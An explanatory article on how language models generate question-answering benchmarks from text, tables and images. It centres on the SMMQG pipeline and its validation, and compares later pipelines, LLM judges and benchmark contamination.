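# Benchmark questions written by language models from source documents, and how human raters validate them

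## Why language models are used to write test questions

Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with agreed answers, to compare AI systems. People wrote the questions in many of the best-known benchmarks, but a language model can also write them. Given some documents, the model produces a question, an answer and a note of the passages that support them, and it can repeat this thousands of times. The practice appeals most to people who build systems that answer questions about particular documents, because a ready-made test for those documents seldom exists.

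*Synthetic Multimodal Question Generation* (Wu, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) describes SMMQG, a pipeline for generating questions from text, tables and images. The team used it with GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, to write 1,024 questions from Wikipedia pages, and paid people to rate a sample of them.

### One question and its parts

Here is one of the examples that Wu and colleagues picked out to show what the pipeline can do, with the wording slightly shortened.

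| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Which colours are in the logo of the NBA team that plays in Washington, D.C., in the Eastern Conference's Southeast Division? |
| Text source | A Wikipedia passage on the Washington Wizards, a professional basketball team. It gives their city, their conference and division, and their home arena. |
| Image source | The team's logo, with the caption "Washington Wizards" and a machine-written description, "Washington Wizards Basketball Team Logo" |
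| Reference answer | The team is the Washington Wizards, and its logo uses red, white, blue and silver. |

The table shows one item, which consists of a test question, its reference answer and the sources it rests on. A source is a passage, table or image from the documents, and its modality is the form it takes. This item has one text source and one image source. A question that needs sources of at least two modalities is a cross-modal question. Here the reader has to work out from the passage which team the question means and then look at the team's logo. A text search can find the logo through its attached description, but the description doesn't mention colours, so a system that sees only the description can find the right source and still be unable to answer the question.

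The question can be answered without using both sources. The caption contains the word "Washington", so anyone who knows a little basketball can answer without the passage. A model that learned the Wizards' colours in training can answer without either source.

### What the items test

Items like this one test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, so it can't answer questions about a contract written last week. In a RAG system, a retriever first searches a document collection and returns the few sources that seem most relevant to the query. The answering model then reads those sources along with the question and writes a reply.

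A wrong answer does not show whether the retriever or the answering model failed. Because each question lists its sources, a tester can check the two separately, by counting how many of the listed sources the retriever found and by grading what the answering model writes when given the right sources. Wu and colleagues did this with the SMMQG questions. They concede that this is an easier test than running the whole system, since the answering model is never missing a source that the retriever failed to find.

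*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is useful to test reading and retrieval separately. It put 1,452 questions about real-world PDFs to nine models, once with the correct pages and once with the three pages that a retriever ranked highest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.5% with the correct pages and 51.7% with the retrieved ones, while Google's smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 39.1% and 37.1%. A better retriever would help Gemini a lot but Gemma very little, because Gemma mostly fails at reading. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 81.7% and 74.9%, so both reading and retrieval still had room to improve in October 2026.

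People also make more mistakes when they have to search for the relevant pages. Borchmann and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search*, built MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDFs. Human testers answered 99.4% of its test questions correctly when given the right pages, and 82.2% when they had to find the pages with a keyword search tool.

Someone then has to grade the replies. SMMQG's reference answers run to a sentence or more, and two correct replies may share few words. Borchmann and colleagues first tried string matching on MADQA, where answers are short, but human review found that 35% of the replies scored zero were correct. The usual remedy is an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers. SMMQG's judge is given the question, the sources, the reference answer and the candidate reply. It writes an explanation, then gives 0 for a wrong answer,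 1 for one with a gap or small inaccuracy, or 2 for a correct one. Its instructions describe the reference answer as only a guide, since a different answer may also be right.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote SMMQG's questions, judged the answers, and scored highest among the models tested. Wu and colleagues list its writing and judging roles among the possible reasons, but note that it may simply have been the strongest model. Where researchers have checked, LLM judges have agreed fairly well with people. In *SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test on scientific papers by a different team, a human expert agreed with the LLM judge on 92 of 100 replies. *SciDocBench* still used fixed rules instead of a judge for 57 of its 124 questions, where the answer was a value, a label or an ordering that software could compare directly.

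### Why not have people write the questions?

The most obvious reason is the amount of human labor that language models could save. MADQA took over 1,200 hours of professional annotation, or about 32 minutes per question, although its answers are short, such as a number, a name or a list. *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,000 hours for 3,099 queries over 26,000 pages, or nearly four hours per query. Those hours cover much more than writing queries, some of which a model drafted. The 76 annotators also judged which pages were relevant, drew boxes around the evidence and wrote answers. For the 15,000 questions of VELD-QA, Sourati and colleagues needed annotation teams of 19, 33 and 26 people.

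Using a model to write questions shifts some of this work from writing to checking. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, generated multiple-choice problems from machine learning and finance textbooks and asked domain experts to solve a sample. The experts took about 24 minutes per problem, only somewhat less than the 32 minutes that MADQA needed for a whole question, though the comparison is rough because the textbook problems were hard by design. The saving came from checking only a random tenth of the problems, plus some that at least one of two leading models had got wrong. Checking a sample gives an estimate of the error rate but leaves errors in the unchecked problems uncorrected.

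*ViDoRe Benchmark V2* (Macé, Loison and Faysse, 2025) is more pessimistic about unsupervised generation. According to the paper, it often produces irrelevant or trivial queries, and filtering them by hand is essential and expensive.

Public tests also become less useful over time, partly because their questions and answers can end up in the data on which developers train new models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for such leaks by giving models a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them write past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with further questions from the same test, in order and with their answers, including a typo from the original. This method recovered 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks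 from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. Two of the other models lost 1.5 points or less, so the effect varies greatly between developers. Coding tests for agents leak too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described that test, which the whole industry had used since 2024, as increasingly contaminated and recommended another.

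Loison and colleagues kept two of their ten datasets secret to guard against leaks. If questions do leak, a language model pipeline can write new ones from the same book, and Islam and colleagues give this as a main reason for building theirs.

Regenerating questions doesn't help when the source documents have themselves leaked into training data, though, because a new question about an old Wikipedia page is still about an old fact. Borchmann and colleagues gave six leading models the MADQA questions without any documents, and the models got 11.2% right on average. The researchers attributed about 3 points of that to lucky guesses on yes/no and two-way questions and the other 8 to facts the models remembered from training. The same kind of check on VELD-QA produced scores between 11.6% and 21.4%. SMMQG's Wikipedia sources date from January 2020, so its questions are at least as exposed.

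A test can also become too easy without any leak. The first ViDoRe benchmark, a public test of document search, scored retrievers from 0 to 100 on how well they placed the relevant pages among their first five results. The original ColPali retriever averaged 81.3. By March 2025 the top retrievers had passed 90, and Macé and colleagues judged that some of the tasks no longer gave a useful signal. Tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A model can write replacements that quickly, but it is less certain that it can write hard ones. Islam and colleagues dropped their easy and medium settings because the resulting problems, many of them requests for a definition, barely distinguished between models.

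The last reason is that nobody outside a company can write a test on its private files, however much human effort goes into public benchmarks. Borchmann and colleagues acknowledge that their public PDFs may underrepresent internal policies, clinical workflows and procurement forms. A company can use a question-writing model to produce a test from its own archive, with the mix of modalities its staff will ask about.

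That mix can change which model scores higher. In Wu and colleagues' SMMQG results, when given the right sources, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 scored 97.0 on questions about a single image and 71.3 on questions about a single table, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 92.0 and 91.2. In 2024, a firm with a photo archive might well have chosen a different model from a firm with an archive of spreadsheets, and a single average would not have shown why.

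### MMQA, the crowdsourced yardstick

To judge SMMQG's questions, Wu and colleagues compared them with those in MMQA, which covers the same three modalities and many subjects, and includes some questions of a similar style. In *MultiModalQA*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2021) assembled MMQA from Wikipedia text, tables and images, and SMMQG's questions draw on that same collection.

Talmor's team started with tables from English Wikipedia, which had roughly three million in January 2020, and kept about 700,000 that had 10 to 25 rows and at least three associated images. Names in the cells link to other Wikipedia pages, so a table of an actor's films leads to a poster for each film. The same names also connected the tables to paragraphs of text.

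The team then gathered simple questions in a single modality. Software produced the table questions by filling in a template. The image questions came from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform where people do short paid tasks. The text questions came from three existing datasets, one of which consists of real Google searches.

Software then combined the simple questions into harder ones using 16 templates. One operation replaces a name in one question with a second question whose answer is that name. For example, "Where was Barack Obama born?" becomes "Where was the 44th president of the USA born?" The Wizards item has the same structure.

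The joined questions read like database queries, so crowdworkers rephrased them in ordinary English. One worker rewrote each question and one to three others checked it. Workers earned a bonus for wording that differed greatly from the template. They earned another when a baseline model answered their first version correctly and their revised version wrongly. The second bonus encouraged harder questions, but it would have rewarded confusing wording equally.

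The 971 workers produced 29,918 questions, 35.7% of them cross-modal, at an average of $0.33 each, or about $9,900 in total. This weakens the cost argument for using language models, since human work is cheap when templates generate the questions and people only reword them. In exchange, as Talmor and colleagues acknowledge, the mix of questions does not come from a natural source, so it does not reflect what people set out to ask.

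MMQA is human-written only in a loose sense. People wrote its image questions and reworded the rest, but software determined how the parts fit together. MADQA, where trained annotators wrote every question from the documents, would have been a harder comparison, but it did not exist in 2024. Matching MMQA shows that a pipeline can compete with cheap crowdsourcing, which is easier than matching experts.

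Correct answers are one part of comparing a generated test with a human-written one, and generated tests can do well there. In Islam and colleagues' study, experts found wrong reference answers in 3% of a random sample of the machine learning problems and in none of the finance ones. But a test with correct answers can still be so easy that good and mediocre systems score similarly. It can also favour models similar to the one that wrote it. Borchmann and colleagues raise this objection even against generated questions that people have verified, because the model still influences which kinds of question appear.

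## How SMMQG turns text, tables and images into questions

A question-writing model can influence a test wherever it makes a choice. In SMMQG, the user sets the style of each question and the modalities of its sources. A retriever and GPT-4-Turbo do the rest in five steps. They pick a starting source, name a subject it covers, look up related sources, write a question from some of them and check the result.

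### Sources, styles and the triple M

Software first splits the documents into text passages, tables and images. A table becomes lines of text under its title, with vertical bars between the cells. An image keeps its caption and gains a verbalisation, a written description of what the picture shows. Wu and colleagues produced the verbalisations by giving LLaVA, an open model that reads images, each picture with its caption and asking for a full description. The descriptions vary in detail. For the cover of an album by the country singer Anita Cochran, LLaVA mentioned the singer, her guitar and her white shirt, but its description of the Washington Wizards logo was only a label.

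Verbalisations let text-only components search for images and identify their subjects. When GPT-4-Turbo writes a question about an image, it receives the image itself and the caption. A poor verbalisation can therefore keep the search from finding a good image, but it can't introduce a mistake into the reference answer. Some later pipelines depend more heavily on descriptions. *MiRAGE* (2026) reports that a text-only model can write multimodal questions about technical documents if written descriptions of the images are available. Such a model could not have written the Wizards question, whose answer is visible only in the image.

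The user requests modalities with a triple of whole numbers, M, giving the number of text, table and image sources in that order. M = (1, 1, 0) means a question that needs one text passage and one table, and M = (0, 0, 1) means a question about a single image. M = (2, 1, 0) would mean two passages and a table, but Wu and colleagues left questions with three or more sources to future work.

SMMQG requests each question style with a descriptive paragraph and three worked examples. To add a style, a user only has to write a new paragraph and new examples. This makes the pipeline easy to adapt, but the generated questions also tend to resemble the examples. According to *UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025), reusing the same few examples can bias a test. That benchmark uses 10 to 15 templates for each question type in each subject area.

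### Picking a starting source

SMMQG starts by randomly picking one source, the seed. If every source were equally likely to be picked, the seed would often be an outlier, a source unrelated to anything else in the documents. Wu and colleagues found it hard to build coherent questions around outliers, so they gave each source a weight, w, that measures how isolated it is.

To compute w, they used E5-Large, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The weight w is the average cosine distance from a source to its five nearest neighbours, and the probability of picking source i is

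p(i) = exp(−β · w(i)) / Σ exp(−β · w(j))

where the sum runs over all the sources. Wu and colleagues call β a temperature and set it to 0.1.

For example, a source with close neighbours (w = 0.1) gets exp(−0.01) = 0.990 before the division by the sum, and an isolated source (w = 0.5) gets exp(−0.05) = 0.951. The first source is only about 1.04 times as likely to be picked, which is close to the even draw that the formula was supposed to replace.

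However, a temperature is usually a divisor. If the team's code divided w by 0.1 instead of multiplying, the two values would be exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−5) = 0.0067, and the first source would be about 55 times as likely as the second. It is unclear from the paper which version the team ran. Wu and colleagues report choosing 0.1 after inspecting the output by hand. That fits division slightly better, since a small change to β in the printed formula would have made no visible difference.

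Real distances are probably smaller than in this example. The model card for the first version of *E5-large* gives cosine similarities between about 0.7 and 1.0. If the second version, which SMMQG used, has a similar range, distances would rarely exceed 0.3. Between w = 0 and w = 0.3, the printed formula favours the less isolated source by a factor of 1.03, while dividing by 0.1 favours it by a factor of 20. Anyone rebuilding SMMQG would have to try both versions of the formula.

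Drawing seeds evenly would do limited harm, because a seed supplies only a topic. The later steps can reject a topic that doesn't lead to a usable question, so most outliers would waste an attempt rather than produce a bad question.

### From the seed to a set of candidates

GPT-4-Turbo reads the seed and names one prominent entity in it, such as "tennis", "Japan" or "machine learning". If the seed is an image, the model reads the caption and the verbalisation. The team raised the model's randomness setting because this gave more varied entities and so more varied questions. They also instructed the model to choose general, widely known entities. Other sources are more likely to cover a well-known entity, but models also tend to have learned more about famous subjects, so this instruction may make the questions easier to answer without any sources.

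E5-Large then searches the collection using the entity's name as the query and retrieves twice as many candidates of each modality as M requires. For M = (1, 1, 0), it returns two text passages and two tables, which gives the question-writing model four possible pairs. Wu and colleagues found that having more sources to choose from improved the questions. They also note that the unused candidates could serve as distractors, since they resemble the right sources.

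The search has no random element, so the same entity and the same M should always return the same candidates. Nearly all the variety in the finished test must therefore come from the entities and the styles. The seed may not be among the candidates, because the search uses only the entity's name.

For images, E5-Large matches the entity against captions and verbalisations. Wu and colleagues also tried CLIP, which places pictures and text in one shared space so that a text query can find a picture directly. Text search gave better results, which they attribute to the many long passages and tables in the collection.

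### Writing the question or declining to

GPT-4-Turbo then receives the candidates, the style description with its examples, and M. It chooses the sources, writes the question and a reference answer, and cites the chosen sources by number. Its instructions require a question that a reasonable person might ask and that cannot be answered if any chosen source is removed. The question also must not mention "the table" or "the image".

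If the model can't meet these rules, it should reply "None". The instructions for text and tables add that declining is better than breaking a rule. The model should also decline to write a numerical question if the passages contain no numbers or allow no calculation, and a comparison question if it can't be sure that the two subjects belong to the same category.

The option to decline matters because a random topic will often bring together barely related sources, and a model that had to write a question would combine them anyway. SMMQG can instead discard the attempt and start from another seed, which takes only computing time. However, the finished test contains only questions that GPT-4-Turbo judged it could write, which may favour GPT-4-Turbo when it later answers them.

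The instructions for images differ in requiring the question to contain the caption of each image it uses. For the Cochran album, GPT-4-Turbo asked, in slightly shortened form, which instrument Anita Cochran is holding on the cover of "Back to You". The caption makes clear which picture is meant, but it also puts the exact words of the source into the question, which makes the source easier to find by keyword. Since LLaVA's description mentions the guitar, a system that can't read images could still answer.

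*CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) treats borrowed wording as a fault. A model checks whether a question reuses distinctive phrases from its source, which would let a keyword search find the passage without any understanding. If it does, the pipeline has the question rewritten. The sources are text only, and an image may be harder to refer to without borrowing words from its caption.

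### Joining two questions into a multi-hop one

A multi-hop question depends on an intermediate answer that the question does not state. GPT-4-Turbo can write one in the ordinary way, but Wu and colleagues got better ones more reliably by building each from two simple questions.

The pipeline splits the candidate sources into two groups, by modality for a cross-modal question and at random otherwise. GPT-4-Turbo uses one group to write a question about the entity that mentions it by name, and the other group to write a question whose answer is the entity. It then replaces the name in the first question with the second question.

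For the Wizards item, the entity is the Washington Wizards. The logo would have led to a question like "Which colours are in the Washington Wizards logo?" and the text passage to one like "Which NBA team from Washington, D.C., plays in the Southeast Division?" Replacing the team's name in the first question with the description from the second gives the final question. SMMQG joins the two answers in the same way, so the reference answer identifies the team and then lists the colours. The item keeps the sources of both questions.

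Talmor and colleagues joined MMQA's questions in the same way, using templates and crowdworkers. In SMMQG, one model handles every stage and can decline at each one. The question about the entity must not ask who someone is or what a company is known for. The question that leads to the entity should have only one likely answer. When the model joins the two, it should reply "None" if the sources of one question can answer the other, if a reader can skip the hidden step, or if the result sounds awkward.

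Wu and colleagues' published examples suggest that the model did not always follow these rules. In the Wizards item, the logo's caption reveals most of the hidden step. Another multi-hop question asks for the background colour of the flag of "the location" that hosts the Echigo-Tsumari Art Triennial. The festival takes place in a region of Japan, so a reader could reasonably look up the region's flag or the national one.

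### Does every question need all its sources?

The last step applies three checks and discards any item that fails any of them. Software checks that the modalities of the chosen sources match M. GPT-4-Turbo checks that the question fits its style and, according to the paper's description of the method, that the answer is correct and the question requires every source.

The verification prompts printed in the paper's appendix don't match this description. One is for text and tables and the other is for images, and both require only that the answer follow from the sources and that the question match its style. The requirement that every source be needed appears in the instructions for writing the question but in neither verification prompt, so, judging by the printed prompts, nothing checked afterwards whether the model had met it. The team may have run a fuller prompt than the one it printed,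 and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The crowdworkers who later rated the items didn't check this either, because they were asked whether every source was relevant, and a relevant source can still be unnecessary.

A third criterion would probably have solved only part of the problem. Sharma and colleagues use one, asking a model whether each quoted passage behind a question is necessary or redundant. To measure necessity directly, they then gave Claude Opus 5 each question with all its quotes, kept the questions it answered correctly, and removed one quote at a time. Depending on the document collection, only 49% to 67% of the removals led to a wrong answer. The figure for questions with several quotes must be lower, because the average includes questions with a single quote, where a removal leaves the model nothing to read.

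Some of the shortfall arises because "needed" has two meanings. Sharma and colleagues point out that a linking passage can help a system find the answer but be useless to a reader who already has the final passage. Such a passage qualifies as needed under their prompt for multi-hop questions but not under their removal test. The text passage in the Wizards item is an example.

*CrossModalQA* (2026) reports the same effect on a larger scale. Overall, GPT-4o answered its questions much better with the right texts and images together than with either alone. But when an early step in a question was supposed to lead to a particular image, GPT-4o did better with the images alone than with both. The paper's explanation is that the image reveals the entity the reader was meant to work out.

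Wu and colleagues gave the answering models the right sources, so SMMQG's multi-hop scores on items like the Wizards one may reflect simply looking at a picture rather than two steps of reasoning.

A stricter method is to test each question with sources removed before accepting it. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for *SMMBench*, a test of how well AI agents combine information from chats, documents, tables and images. They started with questions from existing public benchmarks, and 9,454 remained after a check for correct answers. They then hid one piece of evidence at a time and kept a question only if a strong model could no longer answer it as before. Only 1,877 questions (20%) passed. Most of the rejected questions came from one large set about users' personal preferences, but without that set, still only 41% passed. These rates don't apply to SMMQG, because the questions came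 from other benchmarks and some were rewritten. They do suggest that many questions that list several sources can be answered without one of them.

*Demystifying deep search* (2025) applies the same rule to chains of Wikipedia facts. A model must answer correctly with the full chain and fail when any one link is removed. A person then spends two to three minutes per question trying to answer it with and without the evidence. The removal test also catches questions the model can answer from memory, which a prompt about necessity would probably miss.

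### What the checks can't catch

Two of the paper's hand-picked examples have problems unrelated to necessity. One numerical question asks for the average position of Pavlo Cherepin, a rally competitor, in the 2014 season. The reference answer, 1.5, correctly averages the four 2014 results in the source table. But every row of the table, across all seasons, shows a first, second or third place, so it looks like a list of podium finishes. If it is, the table leaves out any worse results from 2014 and can't answer the question.

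A verifier given only the table and its title, "Pavlo Cherepin", would have to detect this pattern to reject the question. Criterion one requires only that the answer can be inferred from the source, and a careless reader would conclude that it can.

The other example asks for the attendance when the Baltimore Colts, an American football team, played the Miami Dolphins in 1975. The teams met twice that year, and the reference answer correctly gives both attendances. But the question implies a single match, so a reply with one figure could lose marks because of a flaw in the question.

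### The 1,024 Wikipedia items

Wu and colleagues ran the pipeline on the Wikipedia material that Talmor's team had collected for MMQA, about 232,000 text passages, 57,000 captioned images and 12,000 tables. They first dropped passages shorter than 200 characters, because these rarely contain enough for a good question. The run produced 1,024 items in five styles. They later used the same prompts and settings on a biology textbook. The examples below are slightly reworded.

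| Style | Items | Sources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | 158 | One text, table or image | What age group was the NBC Kids programming block for? |
| Compare and contrast | 227 | Any pair | How do the logos of the French Open and the US Open tennis championships compare? |
| Numerical | 208 | One text or table, or a pair without images | How long after the first Academy Awards was Dustin Hoffman first nominated? |
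| Compound | 206 | Any pair | What scale does the NFL use for passer rating, and who leads the league in career passing yards? |
| Multi-hop | 225 | Any pair except two images | What is the background colour of the flag of the place that hosts the Echigo-Tsumari Art Triennial? |

Together the styles cover text, tables and images individually and all six pairs, including pairs of the same modality. A compound question joins two extraction questions with "and", so it normally needs both sources. It needs both more reliably than a multi-hop question does, but it is less like something a person would ask as a single question.

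The styles overlap somewhat. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo check every item against all five style descriptions, it put 20% of the multi-hop questions into at least one other style, usually numerical or extraction, compared with under 5% for each of the other styles. The styles also differ in their mix of sources. Extraction questions always use a single source and numerical questions never use an image, so a gap between two styles can partly reflect a difference in modality.

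### What the scores showed in 2024

Wu and colleagues tested eight systems on the items. The systems were current in early 2024 but have long since been superseded. Three combined two open models, one for questions without images and one for questions with them. The other five were proprietary models that handled both. Each system received the right sources, and GPT-4-Turbo graded the answers. The table gives scores out of 100.

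| System | Extraction | Compare and contrast | Numerical | Compound | Multi-hop | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B + LLaVA-7B (open) | 81.6 | 35.9 | 13.3 | 52.9 | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| Vicuna-13B + LLaVA-13B (open) | 89.1 | 55.5 | 33.2 | 73.5 | 60.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen-Chat + Qwen-VL-Chat (open) | 87.5 | 48.0 | 42.7 | 67.7 | 65.6 | 61.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90.4 | 54.6 | 44.8 | 75.7 | 54.9 | 62.7 |
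| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 96.3 | 51.4 | 64.0 | 89.8 | 74.3 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 93.0 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 79.2 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.1 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 99.3 | 89.9 | 85.3 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 93.4 |

Excluding GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the questions, the best open score was 7 points below the best proprietary score on extraction questions and 35 points below on numerical ones. A test made up only of extraction questions would therefore have suggested that a free model was nearly good enough, even to a company that needed calculations from its reports. But Claude 3 Haiku, a proprietary model and the smallest of Anthropic's three, beat the best open system by only 2 points on numerical questions and lost to two open systems on multi-hop ones.

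Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet are the clearest example of why scores should be broken down by question type. Overall they scored 73.9 and 74.1, but Sonnet led by almost 16 points on comparison questions and Gemini by almost 11 on compound questions. Gemini also scored below one of the open systems on comparison questions.

The ranking of the systems also depended on modality. Haiku scored 36.2 on questions that needed two tables, against about 50 for the two better open systems. It scored 80.1 on questions that needed two images, where no open system reached 50. Among the open systems, Qwen was ahead on single tables and LLaVA on single images. The single-image scores come from roughly 50 questions if the split was even, because only the extraction style uses an image alone and its 158 items cover three modalities.

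The ranking of the systems depended little on which model graded the answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which could not read images and was given only the reference answers, ranked the eight systems in the same order, except for two open ones that it swapped. Ranking by a count of shared words, by contrast, put Haiku third and Gemini sixth.

The team also tested three retrievers on the same questions. BM25 matches keywords, E5-Large compares the meanings of texts, and OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP. Each retriever's score was the share of the right sources that appeared in its first five results. E5-Large scored highest on every question style, from 76.9% on numerical questions down to 44.4% on multi-hop ones. The low multi-hop score makes sense, because those questions describe the linking entity without naming it. The comparison may be biased towards E5-Large, since the same model picked the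 candidate sources from which GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions.

On questions about a single text passage, E5-Large found 98.8% of the right sources and OpenCLIP 78.6%. On questions about a single image, OpenCLIP found 84.0% and E5-Large only 20.0%, even though the instructions required the question to contain the image's caption. Passages on the same subject probably outranked the short image descriptions. A system that used only verbalisations would therefore have missed most of the images, and one that used only CLIP would have missed many tables, because OpenCLIP found only 30.7% of those.

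Newer retrievers may have narrowed this trade-off. *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models such as Jina Embeddings v4, which embed text and images in one vector space and need no written description of the image. It also notes that few studies had compared such models with the older method of summarising images as text. The finding that led Wu and colleagues to search by verbalisation therefore applies to the CLIP models of 2024, and anyone building a similar pipeline now would need to test it again.

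## Other pipelines and automatic checks

In SMMQG, GPT-4-Turbo writes the questions and decides which to keep. Later pipelines add other safeguards. Some limit what the question-writing model can write or require it to show its evidence, and others test the finished items in ways that don't depend on its judgment.

### Quotes that software can look up

*YourBench* (2025) describes an open-source tool that builds a test from a user's documents. The tool converts PDFs, Word files and web pages into lightly formatted text, with written descriptions in place of pictures. It then splits each document into passages on one subject, and a model summarises the whole document. The question-writing model receives the summary with one passage, or with several for a multi-hop question. The summary gives context to passages that mean little alone, such as a table.

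SMMQG is designed to produce one question per attempt. In YourBench, the model determines how many questions a passage can support and must quote the exact words that support each answer. YourBench runs several models on the same passages because models differ in the topics their questions cover.

Software then scores each quote between 0 and 1 by how closely its characters match the most similar stretch of the passage. It averages the scores of an item's quotes and keeps the item if the average exceeds 0.85. This allows for small copying errors, but it also lets some invented quotes through. An item with four exact quotes and one that scores 0.3, for example, averages 0.86 and passes. The software also doesn't check whether the quotes support the answer. If the model quoted a row of figures exactly and then added them up wrongly, the software would keep the item.

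When several models write questions about the same passage, they often ask nearly the same thing. The software groups questions with very similar meanings, keeps one from each group and weights it by the size of the group, so a fact that five models asked about counts five times in the final score. *YourBench* treats this weight as a measure of the fact's importance, but a high weight may only mean that the fact is easy to turn into a question.

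Twenty trained annotators checked 2,000 of the questions that had passed the software checks, with three ratings for each. They judged about 85% valid, meaning that the question was clear and sensible and could be answered from the passage and the quotes. The rate depended on which model wrote the questions. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 96%, but its questions were also among the least varied, so choosing a model on validity alone would produce a narrow test. The team's other main evidence, a comparison with parts of the MMLU exam, is about whole tests and provides little information about individual questions.

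### Letting the owner choose who is asking

SMMQG's styles describe the reasoning that a question needs. *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents DataMorgana, a tool whose settings also cover who is asking and how they phrase the question. The owner of the documents describes kinds of user and question in ordinary language and gives each a probability. A health information service, for example, could list patients, doctors and public health officials.

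The default settings offer five choices:

- a request for a single fact or an open-ended question
- a bare question or one that opens with something about the user
- one of four phrasings, from a few search keywords to a long conversational question
- wording close to the document's or far from it
- an expert or a novice user

Together these give 64 kinds of question. To make an item, software picks a random document, draws one option from each list according to the probabilities, and puts the descriptions of those options into a prompt. If the owner wants 25% factual questions and 50% expert users, about one item in eight will be a factual question from an expert. One call to a model returns both the question and the answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore the user's traits when writing the answer, so the reference answer should depend only on the document.

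The distant-wording option avoids the borrowed phrases found in SMMQG's image questions. In the tool's example, the document gives the Amazon's average discharge, and the question asks how much water runs through the river.

These settings made the questions much more varied. Filice and colleagues generated questions from 147 papers on coronaviruses and related subjects, using either DataMorgana or a prompt that stayed the same for every document. With the fixed prompt, 92% of the questions shared a four-word sequence with another question, compared with 37% for DataMorgana. The organisers of the LiveRAG Challenge, a 2025 competition for RAG systems, used DataMorgana to write the unseen questions on which they compared the entrants.

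The extra control seems to lower question quality somewhat. On a scale from 0 to 1, DataMorgana's questions averaged between 0.82 and 0.95 for answerability across four document collections, while the fixed prompt's averaged between 0.96 and 1.00. This is probably because a model with no instructions about the user can ask whatever the document most easily supports. DataMorgana doesn't filter out the failures, since its developers wanted to keep generation quick and cheap. The scores are weak evidence because Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the questions and scored them. The researchers left the quality of the answers for later work.

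### Generating the documents as well

A model that writes a reference answer from a real chart can misread the chart. *SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating the documents too. Its pipeline starts from a topic, gathers material, writes a long report and chooses one of six page designs. It creates each chart as both a drawing on the page and a hidden record of the data points, axes and main findings. The benchmark has 1,788 questions on 200 reports, which average 51 pages and 17 charts each.

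The question-writing model takes the chart data from the hidden records, while systems under test see only images of the pages. Because the records are structured, software can recompute any answer that is a single number, and it flags answers that are off by more than 5%. For example, if a record lists sales of 40, 50 and 60, the software would flag a reference answer of 55 for the average but accept 52. This check removed fewer than 2% of the chart-reading questions.

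Recomputing an answer checks it against the record but not against the picture. If the pipeline drew a bar at the wrong height, the reference answer would match the record but be wrong for anyone reading the page. Recomputation also can't detect unclear questions. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 items by hand and accepted 96. The other four all combined several pieces of evidence, and the document didn't settle what the question was referring to. Outside reviewers might have been stricter, since the two researchers were checking their own benchmark.

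Generated documents let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the position of a chart in a report. In real documents, position tends to vary along with length, layout and subject, so the cause of a failure is harder to find. Five of the eight models that Verma and colleagues tested on generated documents did worst on charts in the middle third. Generated documents are less realistic, however, and the ranking of models on them agreed only moderately with their ranking on a test of real documents.

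Control over the documents didn't ensure that the multi-hop questions required evidence from both text and charts, as they were supposed to. GPT-4o got 79.8% of them right when it received only the text extracted from the PDFs, compared with 36.0% when it saw the pages as images. So most of these questions can be answered without looking at a chart. On the chart-reading questions, GPT-4o did better with the images, as intended, getting 45.7% right compared with 29.7% from the text.

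### Asking a second model for the answer

SMMQG's verifier receives the reference answer, so it may accept one that is plausible but wrong. In a round-trip check, a second model gets only the question and the source and writes its own answer. The item is kept if that answer agrees with the reference answer.

*LëtzCross* (El Bachyr, Philippy and colleagues, 2026) used this check on questions about Luxembourgish PDFs. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote questions and answers from images of the pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered each question from the document, and GPT-5 mini judged whether the two answers meant the same thing. It judged the answers equivalent for 90.28% of the question-answer pairs, and the team discarded the rest.

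The model that wrote the questions also judged the match, which weakens the check. Only 71.50% of the pairs contained the reference answer word for word, and nearly a fifth of all pairs passed because GPT-5 mini judged that a differently worded answer meant the same as its own. Most of those judgements may well be right, since short answers can often be worded in several ways, but a third model could have made them at little cost.

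A round trip can catch a wrong reference answer, a vague question or a question that the source doesn't answer. It can't catch a mistake that both models make, such as misreading the same badly scanned figure. It also doesn't show whether the question needs the source, because the second model may be able to answer without it.

The check also affects which models do well on the test. It removes every question the second model gets wrong, including good questions that were too hard for that model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every machine-written item left in LëtzCross as GPT-5 mini expected. This does little harm in LëtzCross, which measures how well retrievers find the right page. In a test of how well models answer questions, it would give Gemini 2.5 Flash an advantage.

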